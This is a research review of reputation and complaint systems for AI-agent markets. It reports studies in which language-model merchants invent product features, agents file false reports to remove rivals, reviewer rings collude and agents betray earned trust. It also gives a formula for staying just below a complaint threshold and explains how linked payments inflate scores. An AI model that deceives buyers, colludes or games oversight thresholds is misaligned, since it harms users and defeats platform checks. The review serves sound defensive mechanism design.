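*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) built simulated marketplaces from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Language models act as merchants and rewrite their product listings over several rounds. Each merchant sees its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, then decides what to advertise. The fabrication rate is the share of added features that the product doesn't have.

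Telling the merchants to be honest didn't work well. With an explicit instruction to list only genuine features, the four models still had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% when the prompt also stressed competition. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction, including a polite request, a strict rule and an ethical appeal. Only a warning that false claims lead to complaints and a lower reputation helped much, and only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still had fabrication rates of 48% and 43%.

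However, the merchants' other orders conflicted with their honesty rule. One version of the prompt said their "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and another told them to ignore generic disclaimers. A human employee given these prompts might also take an honesty rule less seriously. The high rates therefore reflect how these models behave when a principal pushes hard for sales.

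With ordinary instructions, newer models seem to exaggerate much less. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace in which the prompt asked agents to describe goods truthfully. Across 15 simulated weeks, the five models tried to overstate an item's condition only nine times.

Invented product features also fooled language models acting as buyers. Yang and colleagues showed four models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with false features added. Gemma 3 chose the false listing 80% of the time when it had one invented feature, and the other three models chose it at least 95% of the time. But the buyers saw only the listings and prices, so they had no reason to doubt the longer list. They didn't have a reputation score, which is meant to supply this missing information.

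### A penalty that ignores a few complaints

The platform in this market can't see which claims are false. It sees only the share of a merchant's buyers who complain:

*D* = *dH* + *f*(1 − *H*) + noise

The merchant's harm, *H*, is its fabrication rate multiplied by a factor that grows with its reputation, since trusted merchants reach more buyers. The equation is the same as the earlier formula for the bad-signal rate, except that the detection rate *d* falls as the merchant's reputation rises, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely.

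Reputation, *r*, runs from 0 to 1, and merchants see it as a rating of up to five stars. In each round it recovers part of the way towards 1 and then drops by a penalty *P*. The simplest penalty is proportional to complaints, *P* = *cD*, but this also penalizes honest merchants. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, *c* is 3, and reputation regains half of what is missing in each round, an honest merchant's reputation settles at 0.7, or 3.5 stars.

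Yang and colleagues propose a different penalty, which they call CARP:

*P* = *c*(1 + *λr*) · max(0, *D* − *τ*)

The platform penalises a merchant only for complaints above the threshold *τ*. In the experiments *τ* is about 7.5%, which is 1.5 times the false-complaint rate of 5%. An honest merchant with a 5% complaint rate is therefore not penalised, while a merchant with a 17.5% rate is penalised for 10 percentage points.

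The factor 1 + *λr* penalizes a highly rated merchant more heavily for the same excess of complaints. Yang and colleagues assume that a misled buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no reputation as about one with a perfect score. Under a flat penalty, the most trusted merchants could therefore lie with a much smaller expected penalty. Setting *λ* to 3.6 makes the penalty for each excess complaint 4.6 times as large at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

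This doesn't remove the whole discount, because the threshold is the same for every merchant. Suppose misled buyers complain 92% of the time about an unknown merchant and 20% of the time about a top-rated one. If both merchants mislead half of their buyers, their complaint rates are 48.5% and 12.5%, which exceed the threshold by 41 and 5 points. Multiplying the 5 points by 4.6 gives 23, so the top-rated merchant's penalty is still only a little over half as large. If it misleads fewer than a sixth of its buyers, it gets no penalty.

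Honest merchants kept 100% of their sales under CARP, 91% under a strong flat penalty, and 96% under the Beta score, a CUSUM alarm or an average that favours recent complaints. They kept only 89% under CARP without its threshold. CARP also gave the best overall result with all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales.

The figure of 100% largely follows from the design, since the simulated platform's threshold was well above the actual rate of false complaints. On a real platform, honest merchants with few sales would sometimes cross the threshold by chance. An honest merchant with 40 sales in a round and a 5% false-complaint rate has about a 14% chance of getting complaints on more than 7.5% of them. With 1,000 sales, this would almost never happen.

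A real platform would also have to estimate the false-complaint rate. Yang and colleagues suggest taking the complaint rate of the merchants with the fewest complaints and adding a margin. That works if enough merchants are nearly honest, which might not be true if most behave like the models in this experiment. The right value of *λ* is harder to find because it depends on how many misled buyers stay silent. Yang and colleagues assume a value and leave measuring it with audits to future work.

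### Merchants that don't learn from lost sales

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants did. They could see their stars and sales, and their prompt included the fact that sales depend on reputation, but not that false claims lower reputation. The models didn't infer this well enough to act on it.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a reflection note, called SPARC, to a merchant's prompt only after a round in which the merchant's score fell. The note attributes the fall in score and sales to the merchant's last change to its listing, and ends with "Reverse that specific change this round." In a longer-lasting version, a reminder stays in the prompt after the first fall.

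Any extra text might make a model more careful, so the researchers compared four groups of merchants. Two groups got a placebo note about the organisation and wording of their listings, in the rounds when SPARC would have appeared. The table shows the results for the lasting version.

| Penalty | Note | Change in fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | (baseline) |
| None | Placebo | between 2 points lower and 4 points higher than baseline |
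| CARP | Placebo | almost none compared with the placebo alone |
| CARP | SPARC | 17 to 62 points lower than with the placebo alone |

Fabrication fell most in the two models that had fabricated most, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, whose rates settled at 16% and 20%. When the note appeared only after a merchant's score fell, merchants began to fabricate again as soon as their scores recovered.

Without SPARC, CARP protects buyers by shifting business away from merchants with many complaints, but it doesn't deter those merchants from lying to the customers they still have.

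In another test, the merchants also kept making false claims when every round's prompt explained that such claims cause complaints, that complaints lower reputation and that a lower reputation reduces sales. They often mentioned this in their reasoning, but their fabrication rates stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with SPARC.

Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants with SPARC become honest out of self-interest, because they restrain themselves only when lying loses them sales. A simpler explanation is that the merchants obey the note. The SPARC note includes an instruction to undo their last change, which the placebo lacks. Yang and colleagues also mention that merchants became honest when a version of the note appeared in every round, even when they lost nothing by lying. A useful control would give the original note to merchants whose scores hadn't fallen and check whether they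 also withdraw their false claims.

A platform may not care which explanation is right if the note reduces lying. It could send the note to merchants' agents as an ordinary seller notification. But a merchant who profits from false claims could filter it out, and after a burst of mistaken complaints, an honest merchant would receive an instruction to undo a harmless change.

### Where complaints stop working

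A merchant could try to stay just under the threshold by limiting how often it lies. When the researchers told models that the threshold existed but not what it was, the models far exceeded it, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%. They lost reputation under CARP, which kept the harm to buyers between 0.24 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Beta score did about as well. Under CUSUM, the harm was 0.52 to 0.71 because the merchants could keep selling between alarms.

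A merchant that calculates perfectly would do less harm but never pay a penalty. If the threshold exceeds the false-complaint rate by a margin *m*, so that *τ* = *f*(1 + *m*), the largest harm that the merchant can hide is:

*H* = *mf* / (*d* − *f*)

In the simulations, this hidden harm is 0.023. It rises to 0.088 if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 0.125 if the false-complaint rate is 20%.

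A merchant that misleads every buyer has a complaint rate equal to the detection rate *d*, so the platform never penalises it if *d* is no higher than the threshold *τ*. With a threshold of 7.5%, this happens when 7.5% or fewer of misled buyers complain. The platform could choose a smaller margin, but more honest merchants would then cross the threshold by chance, and no margin helps once *d* has fallen to *f*.

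Even far from the collapse, CARP does not detect small differences between agents. In the earlier example based on the cheating benchmark, the false-complaint rate is 2%, so a threshold with the same 50% margin would be 3%. The two models' complaint rates, 2.14% and 2.74%, are both below that threshold, so neither model would be penalized, although one cheats five times as often as the other. CARP is better suited to catching merchants that lie most of the time.

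The equation generated all of the complaints. No person or model decided whether to complain, so the experiment leaves out politeness, retaliation and malice. A simple formula also made merchants with low reputations lose customers, but real buyers might keep buying from them.

The merchants were also older models. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in a market for data-collection tools, without a reputation score. Each seller agent saw a real record of its own tool's output and was told only to get the tool selected more often. The prompt didn't mention honesty. Over 19 rounds of rewriting, sellers running on all five models began to claim features that their tools mostly failed to deliver. With Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, few claims contradicted the record the seller had seen, and buyers did about as well as before.

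With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the claims had no support in that record. The sellers copied one another until their descriptions looked alike, and buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. On the Amazon tools, buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would get by choosing at random. Adding one sentence that asked for accuracy made the exaggeration mild, unlike in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The problem therefore varies greatly between models and prompts, and the rates of 63% to 80% shouldn't be taken as typical of current agents.

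### Buyers that follow the price

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used language models on both sides of the market, so the buyers had to respond to bad conduct themselves. The market was for credence goods, which are services whose quality a customer can't fully judge even afterwards, such as car repairs. Four experts sold these services to four consumers over 16 rounds, with all eight agents running on GPT-5.1.

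Each consumer has a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and fixes small problems. An expensive one costs $6 and fixes both kinds. The consumer gains $10 if the treatment works and pays the expert either way. An expert can cheat by using the cheap treatment on a big problem (under-treatment), using the expensive one on a small problem (over-treatment), or billing for the expensive one after using the cheap one (overcharging).

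Reputation here means only that consumers could recognise each expert from round to round and remember their own results. They had no public score to consult and didn't see how the experts had treated other consumers.

Recognisable experts cheated a little less in some ways. Among experts with no stated objective, reputation reduced planned under-treatment by about 6 percentage points and overcharging by about 2. But these experts still under-treated 87% of the big problems consumers brought them. Experts told to maximise their own income nearly always under-treated, with or without reputation. In an earlier experiment with human participants and almost the same rules, reputation reduced overcharging from 79% to 62% and under-treatment from 73% to 64%.

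Over-treatment rose by about 22 points among experts told to care about fairness and 11 points among those told to maximise everyone's combined income, possibly because consumers notice when a problem remains unsolved but can't tell whether an expensive treatment was necessary. An expert who wants to keep a customer can therefore avoid the risk of leaving the problem unsolved by always using the expensive treatment. Such an expert resembles the good mechanic in the theory of bad reputation, who chooses the wrong repair to protect his record.

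Reputation had an inconsistent effect on consumers' income. With self-interested experts, the four consumers earned $55 in total over the 16 rounds when they could recognise experts and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. With experts that had no stated objective, reputation raised consumers' income from $103 to $184.

Reputation had only a weak effect because the consumers chose mainly by price and, when prices were low enough, kept buying even from experts who had cheated them. An expert with any customers typically served about three of the four consumers, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment.

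The design also made it hard for reputation to work, because everyone knew that the game had 16 rounds. A self-interested expert has no reason to be honest in the last round. Consumers who expect this won't reward honesty in round 15, so the expert has no reason to be honest then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Standard theory therefore predicts no benefit from reputation here, although people still got some benefit from it. An agent that expects to stay in business indefinitely might respond more strongly to reputation.

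### Records of cooperation among strangers

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games with an uncertain end. In each game, a player gains by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3.

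The researchers compared several ways of encouraging cooperation. Under the two reputation systems, players changed partners after every round and saw what the new partner had done in the last three rounds. One system also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
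|---|---|
| One round with no help | 7% |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' conduct | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's own conduct only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% |
| Contracts that set payments for each action | 80% |

The estimates for repeated play and for the simpler reputation system are each uncertain by about 14 points, so the exact gap between them is unclear. But reputation did poorly even though every record was accurate (*d* was 100% and *f* was zero, in the terms used for outcome signals), so better detection couldn't have helped.

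The models made poor use of the records. When a partner had just defected, they refused to cooperate 80% to 100% of the time, which is a reasonable punishment. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. If agents in a real market did this, an agent could gain by discarding a good record. The comparison may be misleading, though, because only first-round partners lacked a history, and the models may have cooperated more just because it was the first round.

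In a follow-up test on the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated less when given longer histories. Under the reputation systems, the models mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of their explanations, and none justified cooperating as returning a favour.

Gossip worked much better in another set of experiments. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one agent can pay to give another a larger benefit. No two agents meet twice, but a donor in one round is a recipient in the next. If a donation costs $1 and is worth $3 to the recipient, for example, donating pays off when it secures a donation in the next round and the donor values a dollar in that round at least a third as much as a dollar now.

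Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated, and the other two did so 8% and 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then let each recipient post a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Donation rates rose to between 60% and 100%. When the researchers added an agent that never donated, the others gradually stopped helping it. Most models also coped with two cheating agents that praised each other and slandered everyone else.

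When the game had a known last round, the models built for step-by-step reasoning usually did not donate, even with gossip. These models appear to cooperate only when a good reputation will benefit them later, as the theory of deterrence predicts.

Several differences could explain why gossip did better than the histories in *CoopEval*. A message contains a judgement as well as a fact, so agents can learn what the community expects. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told agents which number was good. Even then, some models did worse than with full messages. Each gossip community also apparently consisted of copies of a single model, while Tewolde and colleagues mixed six. Donors in the gossip experiments became recipients in the next round, so they soon benefited from a good reputation.

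### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what the record counts. The gossip reported whether an agent had donated, which the recipient knew for certain. Many marketplaces instead count completed sales. In the second-hand market of Wang and colleagues, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or worse than described. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, this share rose to 33.4%. A score based on completed sales would have missed most of that change, because the share of deals that the platform recorded as completed fell only from 86% to 83%.

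Buyers' ratings might not have detected it either. Buyers could inspect goods before confirming a purchase, but the inspection tool returned the quality stored with the seller's listing instead of checking the item. An independent audit would have led buyers to reject 1,422 purchases. In 1,407 of these, the quality the buyer saw matched the listing.

It also matters who acts on the record. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, a formula took customers away from merchants with low scores. In the credence-goods market, the model consumers had to avoid low-scoring sellers themselves, and mostly didn't. A platform can rely less on buyers' judgement by tying money to a verified outcome. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, with GPT-4o as both sellers and buyers.

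In their market, a seller earns $4 by honestly selling a high-quality item and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Buyers discover the true quality after paying and leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all said they intended to cheat near the end of the game, and 63% said they intended to return under a new identity. The sellers may have got some of these ideas from the questions.

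Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and receive the deposit if the claim was false. A seller who is caught loses $2 overall, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Fraudulent sales fell from an average of 46 to 14 per run, while total sales rose from 357 to 462.

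These averages come from only five runs of each kind, and the benefit of deposits depended on the setting. When sellers could message one another, there were only 7 to 10 fraudulent sales per run even without deposits. During a simulated price war, deposits made little difference. Deposits also require someone who can verify quality, which was easy in this market but would be hard for a security audit.

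A score can deter an agent only if the agent, or its principal, connects the loss of business with the conduct that caused it. This is easy in the donation game, because each round has one decision and a public message about it. Models that cooperated often wrote that donating would earn them a good reputation and help later. But a merchant may change several features at once and then see only that its rating has dropped. A platform could make the connection clearer by asking buyers which claim was false and passing their answers to the merchant.

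## Experiments in which language-model agents report on each other

In most of the experiments so far, complaints came from a formula or from customers with no reason to lie. But the agents best placed to notice misconduct are often rivals of the agent they would report. If an agent loses business when someone complains about it, its rivals gain whether or not the complaint is true. Giving complaints more weight can therefore raise the rate of false complaints.

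### False reports against competitors

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests reporting between agents in three simulated settings. In the first, agents post advertisements on a social network and compete for the votes of simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and simulated users choose the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake whose stock collapses if they catch too much. Each setting has written rules, adapted from real ones such as Meta's advertising policies, and any agent can report another for breaking them. The penalty is removal, and a removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

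Half of the agents are good and half are bad. In some runs, the bad agents are models that the researchers finetuned (trained further) on bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The good agents in these runs had the same amount of extra training, but on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone can't explain any difference between the two groups. In other runs, the bad agents are ordinary models with one of three prompts. The mildest tells them to win at all costs, the next hints that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the most explicit tells them to file reports for this purpose.

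Ye and Steinhardt began with a platform that removes every reported agent. The finetuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the advertising and chatbot settings, a much larger share of the bad agents' reports were also false, so the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Neither the training data nor the prompt had suggested false reporting. One agent explained that it would report a seller of a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

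In the fishing setting, the same finetuned agents filed mostly accurate reports. Overfishing there reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real culprit. An advertiser, by contrast, benefits from the removal of any competitor. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the false reports were strategic. The prompted agents, told only to win at all costs, filed so many false reports even in the fishing setting that most agents were gone within three rounds.

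A second finetuned model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed false reports, and they didn't become more common when the number of competitors rose from 16 to 64. However, the chatbot prompt may have encouraged them. It told all agents, good and bad, to think about how to improve their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. Without this reminder, both groups might have filed fewer reports.

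### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compare five mechanisms. Naive is the one already described, which removes every reported agent.

In Checked, a small language model, the verifier, examines the reported agent's last three rounds of activity and the reporter's stated reason. The platform removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation. A reporter whose complaint fails loses nothing and can try again in the next round.

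Backfire removes the reporter when the verifier rejects the report. This discourages false reports, but it punishes one honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying.

RepVote gives each reporter a reliability score. If the verifier has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *x*, the score is:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *x*)

This is a Beta score that starts with two imaginary true reports and one imaginary false one, so a new reporter scores 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the reported agent. When the total reaches 2/3, the platform calls the verifier, updates the scores of all the agents that contributed and resets the total. One report from a new reporter therefore triggers a check, but an agent with a score of 0.5 has to report the target twice or have another agent report it too.

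Under RepVote, a reporter that mixes true and false reports can keep a moderate score forever. If half of its reports are false, its score levels off at 0.5. If each false report counts three times, the score still levels off, but at 0.25.

EscRepVote therefore makes each false report more expensive than the last. The first counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *x*))

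The penalties now grow with the square of the number of false reports, while the credit for true ones grows only in proportion to their number. The score of a reporter who keeps lying half of the time therefore falls towards zero:

| Reports so far | RepVote | Each false report counts three times | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
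| 100 true, 100 false | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

To file ten false reports and still score 2/3, an agent needs 20 true reports under RepVote and 330 under EscRepVote.

But EscRepVote also lowers the scores of honest reporters who are occasionally wrong. If the verifier rejects 5% of an agent's reports, the agent's score is 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. This probably mattered little in 15 rounds, but on a permanent platform, reports from the most active honest agents would gradually stop counting. Both these agents and liars could return their scores to 2/3 by whitewashing, which the simulations don't allow.

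### Which mechanism worked best

Each mechanism removes more agents as the rounds pass, so its true positive rate and false positive rate both rise and trace a curve. Ye and Steinhardt define normalized AUC as the area under this curve divided by the area that random removal would produce up to the same false positive rate. A value of 1 means the mechanism does no better than chance.

For example, a mechanism that steadily removes 60% of bad agents and 20% of good ones has an area of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for random removal, so its normalized AUC is 3. A mechanism that removes only 6% of bad agents and 2% of good ones also gets 3. The measure therefore doesn't show how many bad agents are still active at the end.

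The three settings and four kinds of bad agent make 12 combinations. The middle columns of this table give the normalized AUC with finetuned bad agents.

| Mechanism | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing | Times best, out of 12 | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 5 | 0.72 |
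| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 4 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and was always well above chance. It needed less verification than Checked in eight of them. Backfire came first more often, but all five times it was against agents whose prompts hinted at or demanded false reports. Such agents report so often that they soon remove themselves. Backfire did worse than chance with finetuned chatbots. A platform that doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect would therefore be safer with EscRepVote.

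How the study classifies agents may put Backfire at a disadvantage. An agent counts as bad if it breaks one of the setting's rules at any point in the run, and most of these rules concern advertisements, answers or fishing. An agent that writes honest advertisements but lies in its reports could therefore count as good, and removing it would count as a mistake. Removing an agent before it has broken a rule could also count as a mistake.

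Small differences in the table may also be due to chance, because each result averages eight runs. In a separate test with four runs, EscRepVote scored 3.40 with finetuned advertisers instead of 2.76. In one chatbot setting, its result went from 4.4 to 3.1, then 6.6, then 3.6 as the researchers increased the penalty for false reports, with no clear pattern.

### The limits of a model as verifier

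All the mechanisms except Naive depend on the verifier. Ye and Steinhardt use Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, because checking every report with a large one would be expensive. When the verifier wrongly rejects a true report, Backfire removes an honest reporter and EscRepVote lowers that reporter's score. The verifier also reads the reporter's reason, so a dishonest agent could try to write a reason that misleads it. The experiments don't include deliberate attacks on the verifier.

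A larger model, GPT-5 mini, decided which agents had really broken the rules. Ye and Steinhardt compared its decisions with those of a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the setting. GPT-5 mini missed 20% to 24% of the agents the stronger judge considered guilty. In the chatbot setting, it also flagged 18% of those the stronger judge cleared. Both judges are language models, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes they share.

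### Honest raters that make the same mistakes

A platform might try to correct a model's mistakes by asking several models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much this helps. Nine models from seven families judged questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

If *k* raters have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about this many independent raters:

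*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

In the main test φ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such models could raise this to at most 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of these errors may be debatable, because the test includes ambiguous sentences on which people disagree. But the result was similar on questions with fixed answers, where the nine models were worth 2.0 votes.

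Choosing models from different companies hardly lowered the correlation, which averaged 0.39 between models from different families and 0.44 between models from the same family. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that mixing families doesn't make errors independent. Stronger judges in that study were less biased, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

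Reliability scores don't solve this problem. When Kohli gave more weight to the more accurate models, the panel's accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Such scores can identify a rater that lies or makes unusual mistakes, but raters that all miss the same kind of harm look equally reliable. If the verifier also misses that harm, EscRepVote would penalise the one agent that reports it.

### Raters that form alliances

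Raters can also coordinate. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a scientific conference in which 50 language-model agents write papers and review those of their competitors. The agents include two rings of five whose members have a pact to help one another. A reviewer can give an honest score, mark a rival's paper down by two levels or give an ally's paper the top score. Each dishonest review has a 1% chance of an audit, which leads to a temporary ban on submissions.

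Ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash marked down outsiders' papers in 75% to 80% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for reviewers outside the rings. With Qwen3.7-Flash, the rates were 30% to 32% for ring members and 11% to 13% for other reviewers.

A ring of reviewers has a good reason to mark down a rival's paper. Doing so may free a place for another paper, but the saboteur can't choose which one. If 70 rejected papers are equally likely to take the place, a reviewer with one of them has a 1 in 70 chance of benefiting. A ring of five reviewers with one each has a 5 in 70 chance, at the same risk of an audit.

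To test whether this explained the difference, Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own papers. The gap between members and other reviewers shrank, but 44% of it remained with DeepSeek and 71% with Qwen. They attribute the remaining gap to bias towards one's own group. But the prompt still told members that they belonged to an alliance, so the members may have been following an implied instruction to be loyal.

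The way a platform assigns raters determines how much damage a ring can do. If a conference picks four reviewers at random from 10,000, a paper by a member of a 20-agent ring has about a 0.8% chance of getting an ally as a reviewer. If reviewers can instead request particular papers and the conference grants 10% of the allies' requests, the chance that at least one of the 19 allies gets the paper is 1 − 0.9^19, or 86%, regardless of how many other reviewers there are.

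On ERC-8004, raters choose which agents to rate, so a larger registry doesn't protect against such a ring. Assigning raters at random would restore that protection, but only if the ring can't cheaply add thousands of identities to the pool of raters. The platform would also have to give raters enough information to judge jobs they hadn't ordered.

### Combining past records with current answers

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, discuss their answers and combine them into one. It uses reputation to set how much each agent influences the combined answer.

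Weights based only on past records are vulnerable to last-mile betrayal, in which agents earn high weights honestly and then give wrong answers. Suppose three agents with a weight of 3 each give the same wrong answer, while seven agents with a weight of 1 each give the right one. The wrong answer wins the weighted vote 9 to 7.

MiniRep therefore checks the current answers before counting votes. A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, and a second model looks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions. MiniRep also checks how well each answer agrees with the others. It then adjusts the agents' weights, combines the answers, and updates each agent's record for the next question.

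It also limits the influence of agents that run on the same model. The combined weight of *m* such agents can't exceed the largest individual weight multiplied by:

1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1)

Three equally weighted copies therefore count for at most 1.11 times as much as one. If the three liars in the example run on the same model and the other seven on different ones, the liars' combined weight falls from 9 to 3.3 and the right answer wins.

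Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and recognising emotions in text. They compared it with seven other methods, including a simple vote, the Beta score and EigenTrust, across 112 combinations of attacks and agents for each kind of task.

| Accuracy | Simple vote | Beta score | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
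| Mathematics, no attack | 59.3% | 55.3% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| Mathematics, under attack | 43.8% | 54.4% | 42.0% | 62.0% |
| Programming, no attack | 79.5% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 77.8% |
| Programming, under attack | 51.8% | 73.9% | 77.9% | 78.2% |

MiniRep's lead in mathematics comes mostly from choosing better answers in general. It was 7.5 points ahead of the best alternative without an attack and 7.6 points ahead under attack. Attacks lowered its result by 4.8 points, compared with 0.9 for the Beta score. In programming, it was barely ahead of EigenTrust under attack and behind the simple vote without an attack. On emotions, it was ahead on exact matches but behind the Beta score on a measure that gives partial credit.

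The older scores also worked fairly well against agents that built up a good record before attacking. In one programming test, three agents running on strong models behaved honestly for 30 tasks and then attacked. Accuracy was 45% with a simple vote, 75% with the Beta score, 78% with EigenTrust and 81% with MiniRep. But the reputation methods all received an estimate of each answer's quality right after the task. A marketplace that waits for clients to complain would react much more slowly.

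The experiments compare complete systems, so they don't show how much of MiniRep's advantage comes from the agents' records and how much from checking the current answers. MiniRep's detector flagged only about 35% of malicious answers in mathematics and 10% in programming, along with 9% and 5% of the other answers. Zhang and colleagues also left out the discussion stage, so the malicious agents had no chance to persuade the other agents.

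MiniRep's limit on copies works only if the platform knows which model each agent runs on, and a principal with many copies has a strong incentive to hide this. Even if the platform knew, the limit would solve only part of the problem, because models from different families also share many errors.

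## Attack tests on scores built from payment records

An agent can file a false rating at almost no cost, and honest raters often make the same mistakes as one another. Some researchers therefore want to build reputation scores from payments instead. Anyone can see a client's payments to a provider on a public blockchain, nobody has to write a review, and a principal who wants to fake popularity seemingly has to spend money to do it.

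Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, treat each x402 payment as an endorsement. In their example, a spam service attracts 10,000 payments from new wallets by promising free tokens, while a background-check service has 50 payments from experienced traders. Counting payments would rank the spam service first, so their formula weights each payment by the payer's reputation and gives new wallets no weight. The first reputations must come from other sources, such as trading records or social networks. Shi and Joo report no tests. Their formula also averages over everyone who pays a service, so an honest service would lose reputation whenever unknown customers arrived.

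### When fake payments are cheap

A fake payment is expensive only if the money goes to someone else. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21% of them, the money went back to the same wallet or circulated within a group of wallets that never paid anyone outside the group. Another 64% were payments between wallets that the researchers linked to each other, for example through a shared funder. Only 15% went to anyone else.

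One group made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the group's funder. This cost the group less than $7,000, partly because the companies that process x402 payments covered the blockchain fees. As with the linked raters on ERC-8004, these financial links don't prove fraud. But a score that counts payments or adds up their value would treat all of these payments as demand.

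### Measuring trust by maximum flow

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, try to give credit only for money that an attacker can't get back. They did this research at Circle, which issues USDC. Their data cover 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers over 157 days from March to August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

Anduin computes a separate score for each buyer. It starts with the providers that the buyer already pays and finds their other customers, called shared customers. Any new provider that a shared customer pays becomes a candidate. For example, if a company uses a data service and another customer of that service pays a translation agent, the company has some reason to consider that agent.

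The maximum flow measures how strong this reason is. If each payment relationship is a pipe whose width is the total amount paid, the maximum flow is the most water that can run from the buyer to the candidate at once without exceeding the width of any pipe.

Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One customer has paid $8 to the known provider and $8 to the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. All flow from the buyer has to pass through the $4 payment to the known provider, so the maximum flow to the candidate is 4.

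Ramji and colleagues also test two looser rules. The summation rule gives each shared customer a separate copy of the buyer's $4 pipe. The first customer can then carry $4 and the second $1, for a score of 5. The amplified rule joins the two copies into one $8 pipe. The two customers could carry $9 between them, but only $8 can leave the buyer, so the score is 8.

The looser rules help because a maximum flow can't exceed what the buyer has spent. Many candidates reach this limit and tie, so the score can't rank them.

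### Why a forged score costs money

Suppose an attacker runs a fake provider that no honest customer has paid. Any shared customer that pays it must be one of the attacker's own wallets. Flow can reach such a wallet only from a provider that the buyer already uses, and the amount is limited to what the wallet has paid that provider. If the attacker owns none of those providers, it cannot recover these payments.

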